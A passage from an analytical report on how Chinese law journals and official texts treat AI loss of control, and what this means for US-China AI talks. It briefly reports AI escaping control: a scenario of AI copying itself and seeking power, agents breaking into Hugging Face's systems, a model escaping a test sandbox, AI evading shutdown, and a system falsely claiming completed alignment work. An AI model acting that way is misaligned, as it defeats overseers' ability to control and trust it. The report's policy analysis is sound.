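Dong doesn't conclude that the warnings are false. She writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and that technical research, emergency plans and practical safeguards remain essential. She thinks negotiators should pursue their own aims while recognising that other countries have genuine concerns. She would give up on a single global framework and let different systems of governance compete, so that countries could learn from each other's results.

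Her argument also applies to China and to scholars, which makes it fairer than the accusation that Americans invented existential risk to help their companies. She could also have included lawyers, who earn their living from liability and so tend to find that AI creates it.

Chinese readers have grounds for suspicion. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay dominant, and AI Frontiers calls Amodei one of the most vocal supporters of controls on chip exports to China. When someone who warns that AI could destroy humanity also wants China to have fewer chips, it is reasonable to ask whether the warning is partly meant to justify restricting them.

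But a warning can be true even if the people giving it benefit from it. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, and fire is still dangerous. Such a motive is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it. A Chinese official could also agree that companies might lose control of advanced AI, but reject export controls that do nothing to stop American companies from losing control of theirs.

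People who offer reassurance have interests too. In 2018 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that AI could not threaten human safety. Liu Xianquan gave this little weight because business leaders want to make money without legal restrictions. Dong's method supports Liu's suspicion of Li as much as it supports a Chinese reader's suspicion of Amodei, but it can't be used to determine whether Li or Amodei is right about the technology.

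Her proposal for competing systems has a similar weakness. It works well for copyright, where China and Europe can try different rules for ten years and compare the results, but badly for an AI system that nobody can stop, because one country's failure could harm all the others before they learned anything from it. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which dangers are too serious for experiments, and that requires judging which accounts of the risk are closer to the truth.

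This may explain little about law journals. Dong is not writing as a lawyer, and a newspaper article for foreigners is poor evidence of what Chinese law professors tell each other. Liu Yanhong did argue about interests in 2019, when she called Sophia's citizenship a joint performance by a state, companies and the media, but the state was Saudi Arabia, and she was complaining about publicity rather than American power. The foreign approach that Ding criticises is the European Union's. Lawyers who thought talk of existential risk was an American strategy would have good reason to say so in print and would be unlikely to get into trouble for it, but most write about other subjects.

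## Whether the law journals follow official policy on loss of control

Most Chinese legal scholars work at public universities, and many hope to influence legislation, so they may write about whatever worries the state. If so, their writing on catastrophe should increase once officials start to worry about it. Officials have published several texts on AI escaping human control since September 2024, so it is possible to check whether the law journals have since paid more attention to the subject.

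### What each official text adds

TC260, the standards committee behind the list of 31 content risks, published the first of these texts, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, on 9 September 2024. The framework covers 26 risks, and loss of control comes last. TC260 wrote that AI might in future obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". It put this under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changing views on employment, fertility and education. The list is broad enough to include foreign export restrictions that interrupt China's supply of chips.

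The passage on weapons is more specific. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposed keeping sensitive data from those fields out of training sets and tracing what people end up using AI systems for.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe it as a joint effort by TC260, the national computer emergency response centre and many outside experts, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It adds a principle that a Reuters report in *The Straits Times* (2026) translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Its scenario of a contest between AI and humans is also more alarming. According to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI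 in line*, the scenario now begins with a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence, so people might not get a gradual warning.

An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first and says that people should keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", version 2.0 recommends circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a limit, and "one-click control", which lets a person stop it.

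Both kinds of emergency stop work only if the operator still runs the machine. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, which anyone can download and modify, but its only remedy for these risks is to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from one model to the next. A Chinese company can't shut down a copy that someone else runs in another country. This is a large gap, since Chinese companies release the best open models.

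On weapons, version 2.0 mainly adds an explanation of where models get their knowledge. Their broad training data provides basic knowledge, and retrieval tools, which let a model look up documents as it answers, can supply more. Sheehan and Singer mention excluding sensitive training data as a remedy, but version 1.0 already included this measure, and it doesn't affect documents that a retrieval tool finds later.

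SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes another addition, a scale of five risk levels from "low" to "extremely serious". The level depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. This scale gives more weight to capability than the binding rules for chatbots, which depend mostly on a service's influence over public opinion. A very capable model with few users could in principle get a high risk level, depending on how regulators combine the three factors.

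In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to Reuters, these list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. An agent that books hotel rooms by mistake would probably count as a loss of control in this sense. Such failures are much less dramatic than a contest for control of the world, but they are easier to regulate because an inspector can test whether the stop function works.

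Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". He also asked the authorities to watch its "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks. His statement mainly gave existing ideas more authority. Version 2.0 had already introduced derivative risks as a category, and the expert committee under the science ministry had used almost the same words about human control in its 2021 ethical norms.

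None of these texts is a law. The two versions of the framework are technical guidance, guidelines don't normally carry penalties of their own, and a speech by Xi is politically powerful but creates no legal duties for companies. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is binding. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the first paragraph of Article 20 of that law, under which the state supports AI research, improves ethical norms and strengthens risk monitoring and supervision. The paragraph doesn't mention loss of control and is addressed to the state rather than to developers.

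The framework can still lead to firmer rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

### Hong Yanqing's explainer

Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote an explainer on version 2.0 and considers its treatment of extreme risk one of the most important changes. In Sheehan and Singer's translation, he writes that it has brought AI's possible "existential risks" into policy. His examples are the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. According to Jiang, he also says the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival and development.

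Hong exaggerates how new this is, because both examples were already in version 1.0. But he is right that they now matter more, since preventing loss of control has moved from the end of a list to the framework's principles.

An explainer is also poor evidence of what legal scholars write when they choose their own subjects. Chinese regulators often publish expert commentaries to support a new document, and Reuters found very similar wording in one on the CAC's website. The explainer does suggest that a law professor can write about human survival without getting into trouble, at least while explaining official policy.

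### The scholars' own drafts

Some legal scholars proposed rules on human control before TC260 published anything on the subject. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) came out thirteen months before version 1.0 of TC260's framework. The draft law's main instrument is a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit before anyone could develop or release a system for them.

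DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) includes an analysis by Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the English translation. Article 43 of the proposal would require a yearly "social responsibility report" on each foundation model (a large general model that other developers build on) from an independent body made up mostly of outsiders. Articles 25 and 50 would require human control through both supervision and technical means, including when a system acts on its own. Zhou considers these clauses evidence of some agreement between Chinese and foreign experts about the risks of advanced AI.

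The drafters didn't define foundation models or say how regulators should decide what goes on the negative list. A yearly report is also infrequent when a developer may release several models in that time. The model law includes socialist core values among its general principles, so a system that stayed under human control could still violate it by giving politically unacceptable answers.

A second group, including Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, proposed another law in March 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) notes that the proposal pays special attention to "critical AI". Georgetown's introduction to its translation of Zhang and Yang, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, instead emphasises liability for misuse, a rule that would allow most training on copyrighted works, and protection for content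 that people make with AI. These are the usual concerns of the law journals. The state would step in earlier under the model law, which relies on permits before development, whereas much of the second draft is about liability afterwards.

Leading drafters of both texts joined a discussion, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), in a Beihang University journal. By then, the academy's model law had reached version 2.0. The editors wrote that most academics now wanted faster AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims and rules. Another contributor, Han Xuzhi, published the article on a rule-of-law approach to alignment the following year.

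The newest draft seems to put more emphasis on the burdens businesses face. Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes released it in October 2026, three months after Xi's statement. Caixin reported that it has specific provisions protecting users' rights and responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy costs for small firms. It may well have clauses on dangerous systems too, but the scholars Caixin interviewed praised other features.

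### Where the national law stands

The State Council first announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law. In its legislative plan for 2026, published on 11 May, it promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The legislature's plan, published the same day, is less definite. Legal Daily, which later interviewed Zhi and Dai about both plans, reported that the relevant bodies are to research and draft quickly, and that the legislature will then consider the results as circumstances allow.

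Officials kept promising to speed up AI legislation. In 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, spoke of accelerating the law and dealing with AI's effects on the economy, jobs and incomes, and said that people should lead AI's development. On 3 November another official from the agency promised to speed up the legislation, along with safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, but Caixin reported that there was still no national law. The legislature met three days later and, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), passed laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

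Much of the pressure for an AI law comes from ordinary disputes. Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws*, describes a Hangzhou company that told an employee that AI could replace him, then fired him when he refused a demotion and a pay cut. The court ruled against the company. For this year at least, judges would probably find a statute on such disputes more useful than one on self-replicating AI.

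### Legal writing after version 2.0

If legal scholars follow the state, they should have written more about loss of control after September 2025, ideally citing the framework or using its vocabulary. Li Qiang's definition of loss of control draws on version 2.0 of the framework, but he wrote it for Tsinghua CISS, a security think tank. Other writing by lawyers and scholars in neighbouring fields gives much less support to the idea that legal scholars follow the state.

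Wang Shao, who teaches at Tongji University's School of Marxism, submitted *The Alignment of AI Ethics Governance and AI Rule of Law* (2026) to a philosophy of science journal exactly two months after version 2.0 was released, so the article could have responded to the official policy on loss of control. Its main example, however, is about drunk driving. A man gets drunk at dinner and falls asleep in his self-driving car on the way home. Wang asks whether he is a drunk driver if the police stop the car, and whether it matters if he is in the back seat or a friend started the car for him.

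Wang proposes that law and ethics should agree on a few outcomes to avoid, rather than on the best human values. Carmakers that meet national safety standards would generally not be liable for negligence, and the law would set firm limits on what the cars may do. This "minimalist" approach is sensible for traffic, where nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad, but it would need to be developed much further to cover systems that can choose their own goals.

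Wang writes that a mismatch between AI goals and human values creates major existential risk, and that a system might falsely claim to have completed an alignment task. Each point gets one sentence, and the sources are foreign research papers and a 2019 essay from a Western alignment forum. The Chinese rules Wang cites on AI values are the binding ones on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. Wang doesn't mention the safety framework, and so apparently learned about loss of control from Western researchers rather than from TC260.

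Law professors Liu Zhong and Li Weimin also came to the subject through foreign material. Their commentary on a commercial website, *2026全球AI立法大变局* (2026), describes American bills from that July. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, restrict and shut them down. The government could order a shutdown if AI killed at least ten people, caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses, or hid from or evaded its shutdown mechanism. A company that refused could pay up to $20 million a day.

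A text like that raises many questions for a lawyer, such as whether ten deaths is too high a threshold, who has to prove that the AI caused them, and what counts as evasion. Version 2.0 of the framework recommends a similar stop function, but sets no fines for leaving it out and names no official who can order its use.

Other authors discuss different risks or resist the official concern. A report by two law scholars, Sun and Yusufu (2026), in *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance*, opens with data security, biased algorithms and liability. Sun Xiaoxia's warning against laws driven by fear of AI came out in June 2026, a month after the agent guidelines. In September 2026, two months after Xi's statement, the law scholar Zou Xuegeng published an article in *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper for intellectuals. The article, which Cowhig translated, begins with criminals who use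 face-swapping and voice cloning for fraud.

The experts in Procuratorate Daily's October 2026 article on AI legislation had an even better opportunity to discuss loss of control. The article opens with OpenAI's decision that August to slow the scaling of its models because of rising risks, then turns to training data, labels for AI-generated content, and liability.

The table puts the official texts and the legal writing in order of publication, along with some work from neighbouring fields.

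| Date | Text | Type | What it does about loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Model law 1.0 | Scholars' proposal | Requires human control, including of autonomous systems |
| March 2024 | Scholars' draft law | Scholars' proposal | Gives special attention to "critical AI" |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Official, not binding | Names a future contest with humans, last of 26 risks |
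| Late 2024 | Xu and Zhang | Law article | Want a safety floor, but warn against excessive concern with safety |
| Mid-2025 | Weng | Policy journal article | Makes it the main subject |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Official, not binding | Makes prevention a principle, recommends emergency stops |
| Autumn 2025 | Hong | Expert explainer | Calls extreme risk a major change |
| December 2025 | Li Qiang | Think-tank glossary | Defines it, drawing on Framework 2.0 |
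| January 2026 | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Binding statute | Requires risk monitoring, without naming it |
| April 2026 | Sun and Yusufu | Law scholars' report | Opens with other risks |
| May 2026 | Agent guidelines | Official guidance | Name "operational loss of control" |
| June 2026 | Sun Xiaoxia | Journal article | Warns against laws driven by anxiety |
| July 2026 | Xi's statement | Speech | AI should always remain under human control |
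| July 2026 | Liu and Li | Web commentary | Describe American shutdown bills |
| August 2026 | Wang Shao | Philosophy journal article | Mentions related risks in passing |
| September 2026 | Zou | Newspaper article | Begins with fraud and deepfakes |
| October 2026 | Zhejiang University draft law | Scholars' proposal | Reported emphasis on users' rights and compliance costs |

Only Hong and Li Qiang clearly addressed loss of control in response to version 2.0, and neither did so in a law journal. The other examples show little sign of a rise in articles on the subject, but they are too few to rule one out.

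### Allowing for publication delay

Articles responding to version 2.0 or to Xi's statement may not have come out yet. Wang Shao's article took nine months to appear. A legal scholar who read version 2.0 on the day it came out, spent four months writing and then waited nine months would publish in October 2026. On the same schedule, an article prompted by Xi's statement would appear around August 2027. Some journals are faster, and Weng's journal received his revised text seven weeks after he submitted the original, but it is too early to say that legal scholars ignored either version 2.0 or Xi.

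Delay explains much less well the lack of response to version 1.0, which already covered the contest for control and the misuse of AI for weapons. On the same schedule, articles about it should have begun to appear in October 2025, more than a year ago. Weng's article on an AI Chernobyl is the best candidate for a response, since he submitted it seven months after version 1.0 came out and before version 2.0. It appeared in a policy journal.

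### Which part of the state

Different state bodies have also emphasized different things. TC260 and the CAC talk about keeping control of AI, while the economic planning agency talks about growth and jobs. In China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026), a senior prosecutor who wants to advance the AI law lists black-box algorithms, poisoned data, AI hallucinations and deepfakes as the new threats. Version 1.0 itself begins its detailed principles with an "inclusive and prudent" approach to AI.

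This makes the claim that scholars follow the state hard to disprove. A scholar who warns about loss of control can be said to follow the framework, one who warns against overregulation to follow the policy of inclusive and prudent regulation, and one who writes about deepfakes to follow the prosecutors. To make the claim worth testing, one has to specify which official text should lead to which kind of article.

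The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that legal scholars follow binding law. They have written about the Interim Measures, the labelling rules and the Supreme People's Court's Opinions, all of which give them provisions to interpret. On loss of control, they have only a recommendation, some guidelines and a speech, none of them binding. This would also explain why Liu and Li discussed American bills that would force companies to build a shutdown function instead of Chinese guidance that only recommends one.

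### Whether the experts came first

Technical experts can also influence official policy. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 include leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in a commentary for the CAC's website. His laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a standards group on AI safety. Technical experts were discussing these dangers years before 2024, so TC260 may have adopted the concern from the experts it consulted.

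The case that legal scholars influenced the framework is weaker. The model law required human control thirteen months before version 1.0 came out, but the science ministry's expert committee had done so two years before that. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that much of the academic debate about AI governance seems to have limited influence on policy. Scholars' drafts can also go out of date before a law is passed. A team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a personal information law in 2005 at a government office's request, but little of its text appears in the law that took effect in 2021.

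Officials and scholars may also have been reading the same foreign research. TC260's scenario, in which AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power, closely resembles the "instrumental convergence" that Western researchers had described years earlier. If Wang Shao could find this work without TC260's help, TC260's experts surely could too. An article on loss of control that appears after an official text isn't necessarily a response to it, especially when new AI agents give both scholars and officials a reason to write about the subject.

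One easy way to tell these possibilities apart is to look for borrowed wording. "One-click control" and the unexpected "leap" in intelligence are fairly distinctive, so a law article that used them after September 2025 probably drew on version 2.0. Articles that cited only Western papers were probably not drawing on it. Researchers should sort the articles by submission date, which some Chinese journals print, because publication can come most of a year later.

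The national AI law will provide a better test. If the published draft requires developers to be able to shut down their most advanced systems, and legal scholars mainly follow binding law, law journals should carry many articles on that clause within about a year. If scholars still write mostly about data and copyright despite such a requirement, the lack of binding rules was not the reason they wrote little about loss of control.

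## What the difference means for talks between China and Western countries

Governments are already negotiating about AI, regardless of how much loss of control is discussed in China's law journals. Observers disagree about how much the difference in framing matters to these talks. Pessimists think it blocks agreement, because each side has its own list of dangers and will interpret any agreed wording in its own way. Optimists think the lists overlap enough for the two sides to agree on particular measures, even if they never agree on which danger is worst.

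Pessimists can point to the Beijing summit of May 2026, after which China and the United States both described their relationship as one of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two official accounts and finds that they differed in meaning, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine. Liu calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity works at a summit, where both leaders want to go home satisfied, but it would work badly in an agreement about emergencies, when officials need to know at once whether the agreement applies.

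A commentary from Fudan University (2026) on the same summit was more hopeful, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. A better reason for optimism is that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't have to agree about ideology, copyright or superintelligence, because their statement covers only that decision. However, neither country can check whether the other complies.

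### What the two countries' documents share

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The documents included government policies, company white papers, reports on new models and two draft laws by Chinese scholars. The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and extracted 430 passages about specific risks or ways of governing them.

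They then graded the overlap on each subject. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant that there were also key differences, and "weak" meant that most of it showed different understandings or emphases. Two of the researchers graded each case separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting the groups affected |
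| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions, bias, models nobody can interpret, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, model evaluations, simulated attacks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on data and computing power, liability, pilot projects |

Privacy and liability are among the subjects that Chinese legal scholars know best, and both are in the bottom row. The choice of documents probably explains part of this. Siddiqui and colleagues left out court decisions and concentrated on texts about AI, so they may have missed agreement in more general laws, such as China's Personal Information Protection Law. Lawyers from the two countries might find more common ground on liability than these documents show, since courts in both often consider whether a company took reasonable care.

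The entry for dangerous capabilities does not show an important difference. China and the United States both worry that AI could help someone make chemical weapons. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, tested models for hazardous chemicals under the heading of "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order instead focused on how much a model adds to what people could already do with the internet.

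A chatbot that repeats a dangerous recipe found in any large library fails a test of content, though it gives a would-be poisoner very little help. Another chatbot that never prints a recipe, but helps a beginner work out why an experiment keeps failing, could pass the same test and be far more dangerous. Two governments could therefore agree to "test for chemical weapons risks" and get opposite results from the same two models, if one tests content and the other tests how much the model helps. Technical experts could fix this by agreeing on the questions and the scoring, without anyone having to change their politics.

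The study has dated quickly. Of the 189 American passages, 161 come from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump has since revoked. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before either version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out. Since then Chinese officials have said more about loss of control, while the Trump administration has avoided the word "safety". Siddiqui and colleagues add that the subjects two countries agree on aren't necessarily the ones most worth discussing. Reliability is an example, since everyone wants products to be reliable.

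An earlier compilation, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), collected public statements about extreme risks from scientists, officials and executives. Computer scientists at Peking University had written that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. The American congressman Don Beyer had said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity was too great to ignore.

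Wasil and Durgin's collection of statements was useful when many Americans assumed that nobody in China discussed existential risk from AI. But they searched for terms such as "existential risk" and kept the statements that acknowledged it, so the collection can't show how common these opinions were. They also say that the search wasn't systematic.

The collection also contains a disagreement about who should make the rules for AI, which could persist even if governments agreed on the risks. China's government wanted an international institution under the United Nations, open-source technology and equal access for all countries. An American bill proposed a coalition of "like-minded countries", which would presumably have left China out.

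### One sentence and three readings

People who agree that "AI must remain safe and under human control" could still expect this to require quite different things. Diplomats can quickly agree on such a statement, and Xi said something very close to it in July 2026.

| Reader | "Safe" | "Under human control" | A clear breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | The system doesn't pursue harmful goals or help people cause mass deaths | People can see what it is doing, correct it and stop every copy | An agent copies itself to a server that nobody allowed it to use |
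| Chinese data lawyer | The company collects personal data lawfully and doesn't leak it | People can refuse important decisions that software makes alone | A bank's model rejects a loan and no employee will review it |
| Chinese security official | The system doesn't threaten the state, its infrastructure or public order | People whom the Chinese state trusts control it | A foreign company's model finds a way into the Chinese power grid |

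The data lawyer's reading comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, which lets people refuse a decision made only by automated means if it greatly affects their rights. The security official's reading is close to what China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026. According to Reuters, Chen warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. If an American company had perfect control of such a model, the safety researcher would be reassured, but Chen might see the model as more of a threat. Translation doesn't resolve the difference either, because *anquan* means both safety and security.

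Negotiators could remove most of the ambiguity by replacing the sentence with three definitions. One possible version is:

- **Event:** an AI system gains access to computers that its operator didn't authorise it to use.
- **Threshold:** the computers are in the other country, or the operator can't confirm within 12 hours that it has stopped every copy.
- **Duty:** the operator's government tells the other government within 24 hours which system is involved, what it has done and how to recognise it.

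Two recent cases show how this would work. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Under the sentence about human control, people could argue for months about whether either case was a violation. Under the definitions, the Hugging Face break-in clearly counts as an event, but the American government would have to report it to China only if the agents had reached Chinese computers or OpenAI couldn't confirm in time that it had stopped them all. In the Kimi K3 case, the operator was the British institute, not the Chinese developer, and there was no event to report if the model stayed on the computers the institute had set aside for it.

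The definitions are clear partly because they leave so much out. They don't cover the rejected loan, which is reasonable, since China can regulate its own banks. They also don't cover Chen's main worry, a model that attacks a power grid on its operator's orders, because the operator has authorised the attack. China might well ask for a separate promise about such attacks before agreeing to report its own accidents, and the United States would want the same promise in return.

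Nuclear law has a precedent in the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster and which both China and the United States later joined. It covers accidents at certain kinds of facility that release radioactive material, or are likely to, if the release may cross a border and affect another country's radiological safety. A government must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith" and tell them what happened, when and where. The convention sets no numerical threshold, so a government still has some room to argue that its accident was too small to matter. A definition can't ensure that governments report honestly, but it does make a failure to report much harder to excuse.

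### What governments agreed in 2026

None of the official agreements so far has this much detail. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Under item seven, the two countries establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, schedule the next exchange for November, and promise a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The item doesn't specify what an incident is, how serious one has to be, or whether either side must report it.

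The US and Chinese governments use different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House's version, which establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list says "AI" throughout.

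"Super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI. A safety researcher who read only the American text could take the term in its stronger sense and think the two countries had set up a hotline for the most extreme scenario in the field, when the channel may cover ordinary chatbots. This misreading of an English term would be worse than any confusion *anquan* has caused.

A channel without definitions still has some value. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted as the summit closed that it had produced no formal AI agreement, and the paper's title argues for talking anyway. Officials who have already discussed minor incidents will know whom to call about a major one. But if governments have no duty to use the channel, each can stay silent, and will be most tempted to when the incident is embarrassing.

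The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish such guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it.

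The two presidents' positions suggest that differences in framing are not the main obstacle. If each government negotiated from the framing of its own country's best-known writers, Trump would have warned about losing control of AI and Xi would have talked about data and ideology. Instead, Xi called for human control and Trump resisted global rules. Commercial and strategic interests explain this better than ideas about risk do. The United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators suspected Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was getting ahead.

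US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result. After returning from Shenzhen, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. It also matters what "involved" means, since an officer who has four seconds to approve each target that a computer suggests is involved but has little control over the decision.

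Britain wants a broader agreement. Andy Burnham called on countries on 30 November to agree that people must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 can't bind its members, and because it works by consensus, the compact would need at least the tacit consent of a US president who opposes global rules.

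China would probably find it easy to agree to human control, which it has already endorsed in principle. Independent checks could be harder to agree on. Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors, but China hasn't proposed, as Anthropic has, placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Disclosure of incidents looks like the most promising topic, because China and the United States have at least agreed to a channel for it.

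### Who attends the talks

Officials seldom write definitions from scratch, and experts have often already discussed the subject. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, talks that include both officials and experts Track 1.5, and talks between experts alone Track 2.

China's main representative in international discussions of AI safety is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, but it doesn't test models itself. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its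 own, and its website was only in English. Its leaders say it has government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build the association: Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; Xue Lan, a public policy scholar; Zeng Yi, an AI researcher; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. None is known as a legal scholar. Singer and colleagues mention legal experts only once, in passing, among the people who might gain influence if the association succeeds.

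A lawyer might have caught the differences between the English and Chinese versions of the proposal the association issued at its launch. The English version calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls on them to give early warning about such systems (进行预警) and doesn't mention thresholds. The English version also calls on countries to combat "the manipulation of public opinion", while the Chinese one mentions only making and spreading false information. These may just be loose translations, but in a treaty, leaving out the word "thresholds" could determine whether a country had to do anything.

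Lawyers are scarce elsewhere too. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series that Yao helps convene, consists largely of scientists. Its participants have called for "red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) recommended five Chinese institutions as partners for foreign safety institutes: two AI laboratories, a government think tank, a standards committee and a policy institute at Tsinghua. None is a law faculty, partly because Elmgren and Guest were looking for bodies that do the same mostly technical work as the British and American institutes.

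Some Chinese legal experts do have links to international talks. Yale Law School holds a Track 2 dialogue with legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that it could take up registration systems for AI models and thresholds based on computing power. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helps draft China's AI rules, served with Zeng on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Li Qiang, a military lawyer, wrote the glossary entry on loss of control, and the Tsinghua centre that published it runs a dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Washington.

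Law journals are therefore a poor guide to what a Chinese delegation will say about catastrophe. Someone who had read only the journals would expect the delegation to ask about training data and reputation, but it might include Yao, who told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". The journals are more useful for predicting how China would implement an agreement. An agreement to report incidents, for example, would need Chinese rules about which companies report, to whom and with what penalties, and the government would probably ask legal scholars to help write them.

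### What legal scholars could contribute

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to add limits on catastrophic risk to the emergency-response system that Chinese officials already use. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs of trouble, response, and rebuilding. The national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. The standards committee TC260 has since applied the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

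The proposal adds "frontier safety policies", which many Western AI companies already have. In such a policy, a company says in advance how it will test a model for dangerous abilities, which results would cross a threshold, and what it will do then. For example, a company might promise to withhold from the public any model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and to restrict access to the model's files. Writing the policy belongs to the prevention phase, and repeated testing belongs to monitoring.

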